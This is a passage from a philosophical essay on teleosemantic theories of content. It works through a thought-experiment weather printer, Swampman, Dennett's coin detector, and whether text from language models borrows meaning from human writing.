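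On Dretske's theory, the slip has no content. Feedback could not recruit it for indicating rain because it never indicated rain. But in a valley where it never stops raining, the probability of rain given the slip is one. Dretske's original definition excludes this case by requiring that rain be less than certain without the signal. The later definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, omits this requirement and excludes only coincidences. The slip is there because of the rain, so the match is arguably no coincidence, and the later definition would then fail to exclude it.

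Neander's formula leads to the same conclusion, because nothing in the weather triggers the printing. The conclusion could change only if "in response to" covers slow, indirect responses, since the dial did respond to rain over several months, through the supervisor. In that case, the best candidate for what the slip represents is the valley's rainy climate rather than today's weather.

Shea's formula compares the chance of rain when the slip reads "It is raining" with the chance when it doesn't. The table applies it to several sets of slips, using the same valley as before. The second row adds slips from a snowy valley, where rain falls on 10% of days and feedback has produced a similar printer that always prints "It is snowing".

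| Slips counted | Chance of rain if the slip reads "It is raining" | Chance of rain if it reads anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Always "raining", one valley | 70% | No such slips |
| Same printer, pooled with the snowy valley's | 70% | 10% |
| Random circuit, before any check | 70% | 70% |
| Tray, checker follows the climate table | 70% | 70% |
| Tray, careless checker looks | 95% | 39% |
| Tray, checker looks and passes only true slips | 100% | 0% |

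Within one valley, the always-"raining" printer fails clause (b), because it prints no other slips to compare with the "raining" ones. It did print others while the dials were still moving, but rain was just as likely on those days. If the region includes both valleys, the result changes, because rain is much more likely given a "raining" slip. Feedback produced this correlation by adjusting each printer to its own climate. Clause (b) doesn't say how large the region should be.

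Clause (c) closes this gap. The difference between the valleys did not help to turn up the dial, because walkers in the rainy valley would have fared the same if the snowy one had never existed. So the slip fails Shea's conditions. This doesn't show that the slip has no content, because Shea's definition uses "if", not "only if". But Artiga reads information as a necessary condition, and the circularity argument gives Shea little reason to add an input condition if content doesn't require it.

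Standard teleosemantics leaves more room for disagreement. Rain explains why taking waterproofs used to work, so the slip meets the clause about the consumer. Whether it meets the clause about the producer depends, as it did for the plates, on whether the printer can have the function of printing a slip when it rains without being at all sensitive to when it rains. The first clause also mentions a range of representations, and this printer now uses only one.

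Millikan's own account of why a beaver's splash means danger suggests that the producer must track what it represents. Beavers need oxygen to escape, and escaping is worthwhile only if there is danger, yet the splash doesn't represent oxygen. According to Ryder and colleagues, this is because when and where beavers splash varies with when and where there is danger, and not with anything to do with oxygen. The printer's slips don't vary with rain either, so by the same reasoning they don't represent it. Someone who thinks they do could reply that walkers need oxygen whatever they pack, whereas only rain makes waterproofs useful. That distinguishes rain from oxygen, but it abandons variation as the basis for the distinction.

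The case against content seems stronger here. If someone removed the printer and the walkers took waterproofs every day, they would stay dry on the same days as before. The rain and the waterproofs are enough to explain why a walker stayed dry on a wet day. The truth of the slip adds nothing to that explanation, because the slip would have been the same in sunshine. The walkers' habit is adapted to a rainy valley, but it need not represent the valley, just as a thick coat is adapted to the cold without representing it.

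### Whether the checker belongs to the producer

Version 2 of the printer tracks the weather only if the producer includes the checker at the window as well as the random circuit. Whether version 2 meets the input condition also depends on what counts as the producer, because the slips in the tray satisfy Shea's formula but the circuit's own slips do not.

Artiga describes a producer as a system that takes some external input and produces a representation as output. The circuit takes no external input, so by this description it is not a producer. The circuit and the checker together are a producer, because the view from the window affects what they deliver. In addition, the walker receives only the slips that pass the check, and if the hut survived because of a walking club's choices, the club favoured the work of the hut as a whole.

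The checker could be considered a consumer because she reads the slips and acts on them, but she could still be part of the producer, since Millikan allows the two to share components. Her being a consumer also would not give the circuit's slips any content. Taking waterproofs is the right response to a "raining" slip only in some weather, but the checker keeps the slip if it is raining and shreds it if not. Her response is equally successful in all weathers, so no state of the weather is its success condition.

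A single mechanism can also work by producing things blindly and discarding the failures. Shea mentions that a dividing cell starts many microtubules, the fibres that help to organise it, and preserves only those that reach their targets. He doesn't count this as representation, but it reliably gets the fibres to the right places. Similarly, the hut reliably delivers a slip that fits the weather even though its circuit is random.

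Once the whole hut counts as the producer, and the club's choices have given it a history of selection, the "raining" slips in the tray represent rain on most of the theories. The slips carry information about rain, and this information helps explain why the hut is still open, so they meet Shea's conditions. They meet Neander's because the hut has the function of responding to rain by delivering that slip. They meet those of standard teleosemantics because huts that timed their slips better did better. They also meet Dretske's if the checker passes only true slips. If she is careless, the chance of rain given a "raining" slip is only 95%, which is too low for indication in his strict sense. This seems a reason to relax his standard, because a club could sensibly keep a hut open for slips that are right 95% of the time.

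If the circuit alone is the producer, its slips have no original content under any of these theories. The circuit has never responded to rain, and the club's choices did not favour it over any other source of random slips. So the first part of the causal argument holds in a limited form, but version 2 is no longer a counterexample to the need for tracking, because it is a producer that tracks the weather and has a random part.

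What can belong to a producer must be limited, or a defender of any random output could meet the input condition by drawing a larger boundary. The checker belongs because her checking is part of why the club has kept the hut. Suppose a stranger wanders into a hut with an unchecked printer and spends an afternoon shredding the false slips. That afternoon, the slips left in the tray track the weather perfectly, but nothing has selected the hut for what she does. Like the crow that lands on the farmer's gate whenever it rains, her slips carry information about the weather but have no original content. If the club noticed how well walkers fared that day and paid her to stay, the slips could begin to acquire original content.

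## Judging a producer that has no history of selection

When a club keeps a hut open because its slips were true, the hut gains a history, and on most of the theories so far that history gives the slips their original content. Swampman, a imaginary replica in the philosopher Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), has no history at all. In the story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, entirely by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica seems to recognise Davidson's friends and returns their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

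Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them. It cannot mean what he means by "house", because it never learned the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning. He did not see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts. A footnote adds that a thing that came about by accident could still think, but Swampman would first need time to acquire a causal history connecting its words and thoughts with things in the world.

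The story extends an argument by Hilary Putnam, who imagined two physically identical people. One learned the word "water" from water, and the other learned it on another planet from a liquid that only looks like water. Putnam held that their words refer to different liquids, so what a word means depends partly on how the speaker learned it. Swampman did not learn its words from anything, and Davidson denied it thoughts because it lacked this history of learning. He did not mention natural selection. Other philosophers used Swampman as an objection to teleosemantics, which required them to reject Davidson's verdict.

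### What Swampman can test

The objection has four steps.

1. Swampman is physically identical to a person who has thoughts about his surroundings, and it behaves just as he would.
2. So Swampman has thoughts about its surroundings.
3. Nothing in Swampman has a history of selection.
4. So a state can have content without a history of selection.

Papineau brings out the appeal of step 2 by imagining a replica of himself. It would seem odd to deny that the replica can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in, or the attractions of the dry bank, even though we might doubt that it can think about Papineau's wife or Nelson's Column, since it has never had any contact with them.

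If the objection succeeds, selection is not *necessary* for content. Checked outputs raise the question of whether selection is *sufficient*. If Swampman has thoughts, content can exist without selection, and if he has none, people need some kind of history in order to think. Neither conclusion shows that selection is enough to give content to a random slip.

The two cases also differ in tracking. Swampman has no history of selection, but light from the water affects its brain from the first moment, and its brain would have been in a different state on dry land. In the cabinet of engraved plates, a keeper copies the plates that helped walkers, but a printer picks among the plates at random, so the pick does not respond to what the plate describes.

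| Producer | History of selection | Tracks its surroundings now |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman | No | Yes |
| Cabinet of engraved plates | Yes | No |
| New random printer, unchecked | No | No |

One can consistently credit Swampman with content and deny it to the plates, or the other way round.

### The comparison with water

According to Shea, Millikan responds to the objection by saying that Swampman would not belong to a real kind. Humans resemble each other because they share ancestors, so we have good reason to expect that what is true of some humans will be true of others. Swampman resembles humans by chance, so anyone who expected the same of it would be right only by accident. Shea objects that humans are also physical objects, and what we know about humans who fall off cliffs would certainly apply to Swampman. Millikan's reply does not explain why content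 should depend on ancestry when other properties that Swampman shares with humans, such as weight, do not.

Neander and Papineau joined Millikan in arguing that teleosemantics was not meant to analyse the everyday concept of representation. In Papineau's 2001 version, it is a theory of what representation turned out to be. People recognised water as the clear, tasteless liquid found in rivers, and chemists then discovered that all of it is H₂O. Putnam's imaginary liquid XYZ has the same surface features but a different composition, so it would be fake water, and imagining it does not refute chemistry. Similarly, we recognise creatures that represent by what they do, and investigation reveals that they all have a history of selection. Swampman would be a fake representer because he has no such history.

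The reply works only if Swampman is imaginary. If the world contained many swamp creatures, apparent representers would not all share a history of selection. Similarly, water would not have turned out to be H₂O if many rivers had contained XYZ.

Peter Schulte attacked the comparison with water in a 2020 article that Papineau discusses at length. Being H₂O makes something water, because it explains the features by which we recognise water. Water also covers 71% of the Earth, but that is not what makes it water. A history of selection does not explain how a creature is disposed to behave today, since that depends on how its body and brain are built. Swampman and a person have the same dispositions, so the explanation should be something they share, which is their physical structure and not their past.

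Schulte suggested that teleosemanticists could rescue the comparison by including a norm in the everyday concept of representation, so that someone who judges falsely falls short of a standard, and selection explains that standard. Papineau rejects this because selection cannot explain why anyone really ought to do something. Evolution may have designed our knuckles for hitting, but that is no reason to hit people. A weaker standard, like the convention that ties go with suits, does not need selection, because any theory that separates true beliefs from false ones provides a standard of that kind. There is also the sense in which a tool is supposed to do what it was designed for, but opponents deny that the everyday concept includes design.

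### Why the features of representation go together

In his own answer, from 2022, Papineau argues that the essence of a kind must explain why the same features cluster across all its members, but need not explain how each member comes to have them. Samples of water, for example, share a density, a boiling point and an electrical conductivity. None of these causes the others, so they must have a common cause, which is water's molecular structure.

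For other kinds, the common cause lies in the past. All copies of *Moby Dick* start with the same words because they descend from one original. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies share keen senses, large mouths and an ability to swoop. Each group evolved these features separately, rather than inheriting them from a common ancestor, because they help in catching insects in flight. Papineau calls aerial insectivores a *functional kind*, and argues that representational systems are one too. Representational systems typically share five features.

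1. Inner states correlate with outside conditions, and the system responds to the states in ways that suit those conditions.
2. A range of states stands for a range of conditions.
3. The system can recognise a condition from many different stimuli, as a monkey recognises a leopard from different angles and in different light.
4. It constructs its final representations from intermediate ones, such as representations of edges and distances.
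5. Learning fine-tunes the whole arrangement.

Sophisticated eyes evolved independently dozens of times, so shared ancestry cannot explain why these features go together. Natural selection can, because it repeatedly favoured animals that were better at fitting their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau concludes that representing something is the same thing as having a state that selection favoured for this purpose, and that Swampman would not represent anything. In 2001 he had allowed that swamp creatures might count as having beliefs if their world contained many of them. He now holds that "belief" names the historical kind, even when we talk about other possible worlds.

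This answers Schulte, since it shows how a fact about the past can explain a pattern in present dispositions. But it matters less for Swampman than the firm verdict suggests. By the same standard, a swallow assembled by lightning would not be an aerial insectivore, however many flies it caught. A biologist might have good reasons to classify it separately, but someone who only wanted to know whether it would catch flies would have no reason to. Papineau grants that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, and that theories of representation without history can be productive. So his argument is about which property the word "representation" names, and he can still accept that Swampman has states that lead it to the dry bank just as a person's beliefs would.

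### The first creature with a new state

*Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014) replaces Swampman with an animal that must really have existed. Suppose no animal yet has any representations, and a random mutation gives one animal, C1, a new inner state R. R occurs when some object X is nearby and makes C1 respond in a way that helps C1 survive. C1's offspring inherit R and behave the same way. R has a short history of selection in the offspring but none in C1. Teleosemantics therefore implies that the offspring represent X and that C1 did not, even though R did everything in C1 that it does in them.

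Peters argues that the actual world has contained many cases like C1, even if traits evolve gradually rather than through sudden changes. However small the steps were, some creature was the first to have a state that did enough to count, and there must also have been a first creature for every later type of representation. In 2001, Papineau said that actual swamp creatures would be a real threat to his theory. He thought that a theorist might dismiss a few exceptions for the sake of simplicity, as a chemist might dismiss rare molecules of heavy water, but Peters argues that C1 is not a rare exception.

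C1 is real, but it is less persuasive than Swampman. Swampman greets people and writes articles, which makes it hard to believe that it has no thoughts. R is one new response in a primitive animal, and few people will have a firm opinion about whether it represents anything, so teleosemanticists can deny that it does with little loss of plausibility.

Peters also mentions Graham Macdonald's argument that if R did not represent X in C1, then representing X cannot have helped C1, so selection could not have favoured R for representing X. Teleosemanticists can accept this, because selection favoured R for occurring near X and prompting the right response, and R came to represent X as a result. Similarly, the first hearts pumped blood before pumping was their function.

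The argument is more troubling for philosophers who, like Dretske, combine teleosemantics with the view that conscious experience is a type of representational content. On their theory, the first creature with a state of the relevant type was not conscious, while its offspring were conscious but behaved no differently. Peters concludes that consciousness would then make no difference to behaviour, although pain surely helps to make us pull our hands away from a hot plate. He notes that the same argument applies to any function that depends on history. This is harmless for hearts, because nobody thinks that having a function is what moves the blood, but it is much harder to accept for pain.

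*Functions and mental representation* also attempts to give a realistic case. It describes how genetic engineering could produce human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection in the sense that teleosemantics requires. Such people would still learn, so they could soon have mental content according to a theory that treats learning as a kind of selection.

### A machine made by an earthquake

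On Shea's theory, R can acquire a function even in C1, before C1 has offspring, once it has helped to keep C1 alive. Shea holds that "stabilized functions" can come from an organism's own learning or survival as well as from evolution. This puts his view of swamp creatures between Papineau's and that of Papineau's critics.

Shea imagines an earthquake that hits an engineer's workshop and happens to assemble a machine that drives along a line to a point T, like the one in his toy example. A random event then changes its internal setting, and it starts driving to a different point. It may have gone wrong, or it may have acquired a new target and reached it. Shea thinks nothing about the machine determines which. But suppose there is a power source at T, and the machine recharged there before its setting changed. Reaching T helps explain why the machine was still running and still disposed to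 go there, so if it now stops somewhere else, it has failed.

Shea applies the same reasoning to two macaques that lightning creates in a swamp. One grasps any grape it sees and eats it. The other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of every grape. According to Shea, there is at first no substantial sense in which one monkey gets it right and the other gets it wrong. After a while there is, because grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and reinforced its way of reaching, while reaching to the right has done nothing comparable for the second.

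Present dispositions alone cannot show that the second monkey was wrong from the start. If they were all that mattered, whatever a system reliably does would count as success, and the second monkey would succeed by missing the grape. Shea makes the point with a system that catches moving objects and then changes by chance, so that the objects glance off the edge of its hand. If we consider only its present dispositions, we cannot say that it has started to make mistakes. Nor could we say that a guided missile is making a mistake if it always lands a kilometre north of its target because it misrepresents its own location.

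Shea admits that the machine case is an appeal to intuition, and says the swamp cases only illustrate what his theory implies. He defends the theory by arguing that in nature, reliable results, mechanisms suited to producing them and a history of benefit tend to occur together, and that this is why explanations in terms of content are useful. New swamp systems lack the history. Shea's argument resembles Papineau's answer to Schulte, but he thinks Papineau concedes too much by allowing that theories which leave out history explain behaviour equally well. The present properties that swamp creatures share with real ones are also common elsewhere in nature, so they support weaker explanations.

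A creature with no evolutionary history, such as Swampman, would soon acquire content. Shea thinks standard teleosemantics would instead deny it content even after a long life of learning. This is true of versions in which learning can provide functions only if evolution designed the learning mechanism, because evolution did not design Swampman's. Other versions do not have this requirement. Garson treats selection among an individual's nerve connections as a source of functions in its own right, and Papineau says it arguably is one.

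Shea's theory, and so his verdict on Swampman, covers only processes below the level of conscious thought, such as those that guide a reaching hand. He leaves open whether consciousness or a more sophisticated mind would give a swamp human thoughts with content from the first moment. He points out that other mental properties take time to develop. Swampman would begin with only apparent memories, but would soon have real memories of the swamp.

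### Functions without a past

Some philosophers base functions on facts about what will happen to an organism if nothing changes. For example, it can be true that one macaque will eat and another will starve before either has moved. Papineau reports that Marshall Abrams (2005) and Bence Nanay (2014) proposed versions of teleosemantics in which functions do not depend on past selection. They depend instead on whether an effect contributes systematically to an organism's flourishing in the present world. In Shea's summary of Nanay's version, functions are effects that *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. On these views, Swampman's heart would have the function of pumping as soon as he existed, and his perceptions could have content just as early.

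Shea has two objections to such forward-looking functions. The first is that almost any effect would be useful in some circumstances, which is also his reason for counting only past benefits. Suppose the second macaque wore goggles that made every grape appear 15 degrees to the left of where it was. It would then pick up every grape, and the first macaque would miss if it wore them. Without a history, it is hard to say whether the surroundings that matter include goggles. The second objection is that it is unclear whether to measure fitness by the number of children, grandchildren or later descendants. Past selection avoids both problems because it took place in particular surroundings and had particular results.

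The other objection is that a future benefit cannot explain why a system does something now, just as the flies that a zebra will repel cannot explain why it has stripes. This objection matters less for a theory of content, which also has to explain why actions succeed when beliefs are true. Current usefulness may be enough to explain that. Papineau agrees that non-historical theories seem to explain present success as well as his own does.

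In 1998, Michael Tye proposed limiting the relevant circumstances, for a creature that nobody designed and that did not evolve, to the surroundings in which it happens to live, provided it functions well there. Peters tests this on C1. Suppose R makes C1 flee from a harmless slithery animal. Fleeing wastes energy, so R does not represent the animal. Then all the slithery animals catch a disease that is deadly to C1. Fleeing is now useful, so R does represent them, although nothing has changed in C1 or its behavior.

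Peters finds this unacceptable if consciousness depends on content, because a disease in other animals could then make C1 conscious. The result is less strange for content alone, since most theories hold that content depends partly on things outside the creature. But Tye's rule makes content depend on changes that C1 cannot detect and that have not yet affected it.

### Aliens who interfere with selection

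If functions depend on history, they may also depend on what would have happened if history had gone differently. Pruss (2021) uses this to raise a problem in *Another problem with evolutionary accounts of teleology*. On Earth, a bird escapes from a predator by flying and later reproduces. On another planet with an identical history, a powerful alien has a script for everything that is supposed to happen. If the bird failed to fly, the alien would move it to safety and return events to the script before the change could affect survival or reproduction. By luck, events always follow the script, so the alien never intervenes.

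On that planet, the bird would have reproduced even if it had not flown. If the function of its wings depends on what would have happened without flight, then flying is not their function. Pruss finds it deeply implausible that an alien could destroy functions just by watching. A commenter on the post accepted the conclusion, arguing that there is no selection on the alien's planet because fitness makes no difference there. Pruss answered that every actual causal connection is the same as on Earth, and that the existence of minds should not depend on a plan that nobody carries out.

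A teleosemanticist can agree with Pruss about this and keep the theory. A swimmer who reaches the shore while a lifeguard stands ready got there by swimming, even though the lifeguard would otherwise have brought her in. Likewise, the bird survived by flying on both planets. If functions depend on what actually caused past survival, wings have the same function in both places. The case is therefore a reason to define functions by actual causes rather than by what would have happened otherwise.

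Koons and Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, argue more generally that evolutionary accounts of function cannot support a theory of mind. In Pruss's other case, the Great Grazing Ground, the aliens actually interfere. Organisms spend a short part of their existence on Earth and the rest on the Grazing Ground. Pruss says in the comments that every organism reproduces and lives forever, so natural selection cannot occur. He adds in a footnote that the aliens can choose mates at random, so sexual selection has no significant effect either. An evolutionary theory of function then implies that nothing in these organisms has a function, so a theory that explains minds by such functions implies that they have no minds. Koons and Pruss object that, on such theories, whether a creature has a mind would depend on remote facts that have no causal influence on it.

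Unlike the silent watcher, these aliens remove the differences in reproduction that natural selection requires, so an appeal to actual causes does not help. Pruss considers the reply that a kind of selection still occurs, because it affects which organisms are born on Earth. He compares this to a sheep breeder who gives unwanted sheep to a less choosy farmer instead of preventing them from breeding. He answers that if selection for a location is enough to create functions, then selection for any property should be too, and there will be a multitude of new functions.

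The reply seems to work better for checkers than Pruss allows. Suppose the keeper of the engraved plates posted unhelpful plates to a hut abroad instead of melting them down. The plates in her own cabinet would still be there because earlier ones had helped walkers, and it would be odd if their function depended on what happened to the rejects. Functions are then relative to a population, such as the plates in this cabinet. A plate could have one function here and another abroad, but that is no stranger than a tool having different uses in two workshops.

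### Looking optimised

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically optimised* if some process, such as natural selection or a person's work, made it good at something. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict many of its features by assuming that it is good at something, whatever its origin. Demski holds that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. Swampman's thoughts fit its surroundings as well as a person's do, so they are structurally optimised from the start, but not historically optimised.

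A difficulty for structural optimisation is that it seems to give meaning even to chance patterns in gas. Gas particles constantly rearrange themselves, and the universe contains so much gas that particles may somewhere, at some moment, spell "1+1=2". The assumption that gas spells out truths makes excellent predictions about that patch of gas at that moment, so its bad predictions about gas in general don't rule the case out. Demski thinks that anyone who accepts structural optimisation should accept that the pattern means something, and that anyone who finds this absurd can choose historical optimisation instead. Even under historical optimisation, Swampman's brain would soon begin to improve the fit between its thoughts and the world, which would give them a history, while the gas pattern would break up too quickly to acquire one.

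One commenter replied to Demski that actual history needs no special role, because it is only one way to explain why a thing has its structure. Another argued that the inventor of the thought experiment did optimise Swampman, since most English speakers who could form by chance would talk nonsense and the inventor specified one who talks sense. Yudkowsky said much the same about a philosopher who stipulates that a random draw produced the right lookup table. But picking out a single item does not give it a function, as we saw with the slips that a checker lets through one at a time. The inventor's choice also has no effect on anything inside the story.

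James Diacoumis offered Demski a way to accept that Swampman's states have meaning while denying that the gas's do. He requires a producer and a consumer that play the right causal roles, whether or not they were selected. Swampman has perceptual systems that produce states and motor systems that act on them. The gas has neither, and if someone reads it, the content is in the reader. Diacoumis concedes that a theory of this kind may not determine which of several possible consumers matters, whereas a history of selection would.

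His condition also distinguishes between printers that lightning might assemble. A copy of version 5 would have a barometer and well-adjusted dials, so its slips would carry information about the weather from the first day. If walkers responded to them appropriately, someone who thinks that Swampman has thoughts as soon as he forms would have some reason to give these slips the same content as those of the original. In a copy of version 1, the random and unchecked printer, nothing connects the slips with the weather. Dropping the requirement of a history would not give them content, because the printer lacks the kind of present structure that makes Swampman a plausible thinker.

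## Checking whether the meaning is borrowed from a language or a person

If lightning assembled a copy of the random, unchecked printer, the copy's slips would match the original's letter for letter. But someone who knew English loaded the four sentences into the original, while nobody had any part in wording the copy's sentences. This may give the original's slips a meaning that the copy's slips lack, even though the printer itself represents nothing. A photocopier represents nothing either, but its copies of an English page are still in English.

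People can also supply content more directly, by building or choosing a machine for a job or by using its output to tell somebody something. Content from any of these sources is derived, because it depends on a language's conventions or on somebody's thoughts.

### A track in the sand

In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant had depicted Churchill, because it had never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict anyone. He thought the same would be true if the track had spelled Churchill's name.

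The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives the principle behind the example, which is that a term refers to something only if the two are causally connected in an appropriate way. An appropriate connection can be indirect. Neither a photocopier nor the ant has had any contact with Churchill, but a photocopied biography refers to him because a causal chain runs from Churchill through the people who wrote about him to the page. No such chain leads to the ant's track. The example therefore counts against the lightning-built copy and against gas particles that happen to spell "1+1=2", but not against a printer whose maker took its sentences from English.

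A defender of the ant's words could reply that an English sentence has its meaning no matter what writes it, so any marks with the right shape are an inscription of that sentence. This reply doesn't cover the caricature, since no language has a rule that lines of that shape stand for Churchill. It also doesn't settle which language the ant's words are in. The letters GIFT spell a word for a present in English and for poison in German. If an ant traced them, nothing about the ant or the track would make them English rather than German. The printer's slips are in English because their maker copied them from English.

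### A poem left by waves

In a 1982 essay, reprinted in *Against Theory* (1985), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine a walker on a beach who finds lines by Wordsworth written in the sand. A wave washes over the beach and leaves another stanza below them. The walker might decide that some agent wrote the lines, perhaps a spirit of the sea. If she decides that the waves made them by accident, Knapp and Michaels think she should conclude that the marks only look like words. They conclude that any text means only what its author meant by it.

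*What if*, a reply to Michaels, points out that he has returned to the poem in many later writings. *Interchange II*, which defends the original essay, adds an argument from failure. Suppose Henry tries to open a window and it stays shut. Without mentioning his intention, we can say that he pushed on it for a while, but not that he failed. This is right about Henry, but failure doesn't always require an intention. A heart in cardiac arrest fails too. Failure needs some standard, which a function or a convention might also provide.

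Misprints are a better test of whether meaning depends on the author. In 1631 printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. The printed sentence caused a scandal because of what its words mean in English. If a text meant only what its author meant, the omission would have left the meaning unchanged. Knapp and Michaels could answer that shocked readers were imagining someone who intended the sentence as it stood. But to imagine that, readers must already know from the conventions of English what a person could use the words to say.

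The wave poem is harder than the printers' case, because the printers were at least working in English. Knapp and Michaels seem right that nobody says anything with the waves' stanza. If it included a warning about the tide, the walker would have no reason to move. But it doesn't follow that only an author's intention can turn marks into language.

### Copies of public words

Millikan's account of language explains why the origin of marks matters without requiring an author for each inscription. Her 1984 book treats public words and sentence forms as devices that people copy from one another. Speakers keep using "rain" because it often gets hearers to think of rain, and hearers keep responding this way because it often helps them. If either side stopped benefiting, the word would fall out of use or come to be used for something else. The word's function is the effect that keeps speakers using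 it and hearers responding to it, and each copy has that function whatever the speaker wants. A liar's "It is raining" still means that it is raining, which is why it can deceive.

The printer's slips pass Millikan's test for copies, because if English speakers had used a different sentence to report rain, the maker would have loaded that sentence instead. The circuit only determines which copy the printer produces today.

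The answer changes if the letters themselves are random. A machine that picks 13 characters at random from the 26 letters and a space will print "It is raining", ignoring capitals, about once in 4 × 10¹⁸ tries. English has no part in putting those letters in order, so the sentence is not a copy of an English sentence.

But suppose a checker keeps only the strings she recognises as English sentences. If English had been different, different strings would have reached the tray. Garson's point about zebras raises a doubt, because the checker's selection explains why the tray holds English sentences but not why a particular slip has the letters it does. Still, someone who spells a word by drawing Scrabble tiles blindly and putting back the wrong ones has surely spelled an English word. If the machine and the checker together are the producer, the slips in the tray seem to be copies in much the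 same way as the Scrabble word.

This checker tests whether slips are in English and never looks outside, whereas the woman at the window in version 2 tests whether they are true. The woman's test cannot give a slip its English meaning, because she has to know what "It is sunny" means before she can see that it isn't true of the valley. The slips she shreds have as much meaning in English as the ones she keeps.

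### How a new sentence can inherit meaning

Many sentences are new, so copying whole sentences can't explain all borrowed meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, discuss this problem for programs that generate text. They examine the view that such programs are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions. On this view, any meaning in a program's output must come from human writing.

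A copied word can keep its meaning without human supervision. If a faulty photocopier accidentally copies a loose page that flies into it, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. The simplest program that Lederman and Mahowald consider copies single words at random from a body of human writing, and each word keeps its meaning. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only luck put the words in that order. They compare it to sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence.

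A slightly better program swaps the name in a human-written sentence for another. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought it. The new sentence inherits its structure as well as its words.

Lederman and Mahowald use this example to work towards a general condition. A new sentence can inherit meaning if the program copies its words from human writing and is causally sensitive to whether that writing is *intelligible*. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. A grammatical sentence can still be unintelligible. As a rough test, they ask whether the program would reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and gibberish when trained on gibberish. Modern language models appear to pass this test.

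The condition doesn't require truth, so a program could meet it and still get every date wrong. To borrow meaning from a language, a producer has to depend on the language, but not on what its sentences describe. This is how a slip can be about rain although rain has never affected the printer.

Their verdict on the lucky sentence about Shakespeare is less secure. All its words are English, and English has rules for what they mean in that order. Someone who thinks these rules apply to any sequence of English words will say the sentence is meaningful, and true by luck. A checker who passed only intelligible strings would largely remove the disagreement, because the program and checker together would be sensitive to intelligibility.

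### A coin detector in Panama

People can also give content to states that belong to no language. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the detector into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put it into Q, so one could describe the device as a perfectly accurate detector of quarters-or-slugs. According to Dennett, it counts as a fallible quarter detector only because its designers, builders, owners and users intend it to detect quarters.

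Suppose the detector ends up in Panama with its mechanism unchanged. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 also put it into Q, because American mints struck them from the same stock as US quarters, with the same weight, thickness, diameter and material. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the detector for its ability to recognise quarter-balboas, Dennett counts the first one it accepts as a correct identification, and a US quarter is now a slug. But if the detector reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance there means nothing, and it gets its new content only when someone notices that it is useful and puts it to work.

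Dennett compares the franchise holder's choice to natural selection, but the two differ in a way that matters for checkers. Natural selection can favour a trait only for what it has already done. The franchise holder can choose a detector for what they plan to do with it, so the detector has its new function before it has accepted a single balboa. The plan has content of its own, and the detector's content derives from the plan's.

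Choosing a device for a new job doesn't change the ordinary meaning of the words it prints. Suppose a sailing club takes version 5 of the printer, the one with the barometer, to a place where pressure often falls without rain. The members don't care about rain and use the "raining" slip as a warning of low pressure. On a dry day with low pressure, the slip is false in English but correct as the club's signal.

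The club also couldn't turn the random circuit of version 1 into a detector of low pressure just by deciding to use it as one. Dennett speaks of new purposes that a device would reliably serve, given the laws of physics.

### Whether all content is derived

Dennett reports that Fodor dismissed the coin detector as irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived content. Dretske and the philosopher John Searle also distinguish artefacts from people in this way. They think there is a fact about what a person's thought really means, and that this fact doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes.

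Dennett challenges them with a thought experiment. You want to see the 25th century, so you build a robot to carry and protect the capsule in which you will hibernate until 2401. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers and perhaps bargain with other robots without your help. If artefacts have only derived content, the robot's apparent plans and beliefs get their content from your purposes, however sophisticated it is. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described people as survival machines for their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's content is derived, ours is too, and comes from our genes.

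The comparison depends on using "derived" in two senses. The robot's content can come from your thoughts about surviving until 2401. But genes have no thoughts, and Dennett himself says that natural selection involves no representation. So if our content comes from natural selection, it is original, because it doesn't come from the content of anything else.

The story may still show that the line between original and derived content is not the same as the line between people and machines. In a letter to Dennett, Dretske accepted that an artefact could acquire original content by learning, though it could not have any when it was first made. Dennett objects that this view denies content to unlearned behaviour. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, and this has an obvious purpose although the chick has learned nothing. Dretske was willing to accept that there are no innate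 beliefs.

Dennett also claims that there are no deeper facts about content. When two accounts of what a mechanism is for are equally well supported, he thinks nothing further makes one of them right, and he thinks the same about accounts of what our thoughts mean. Millikan replies that there can be a fact about the past even when we lack the evidence to establish it. She grants that what selection favoured is sometimes vague, but she thinks this vagueness doesn't spread to everything a creature represents. In her view, when we interpret a creature as rational, we are guessing how selection designed it, so whether the interpretation is right depends on the facts about its design. This seems a good reply where there is a definite history to appeal to. The dispute matters little for a slip of paper that borrows its meaning from English, since both sides agree that its content is derived.

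### Handing over a slip

A sentence can have a meaning in English, and a machine can have a task, without anyone communicating anything. Shea distinguishes two ways in which people give content to things. They can design a system to perform a task, so that the content depends on the system's task functions. They can also directly intend a sign to have a certain content, independently of any task functions, as when a programmer decides what the entries in a database stand for.

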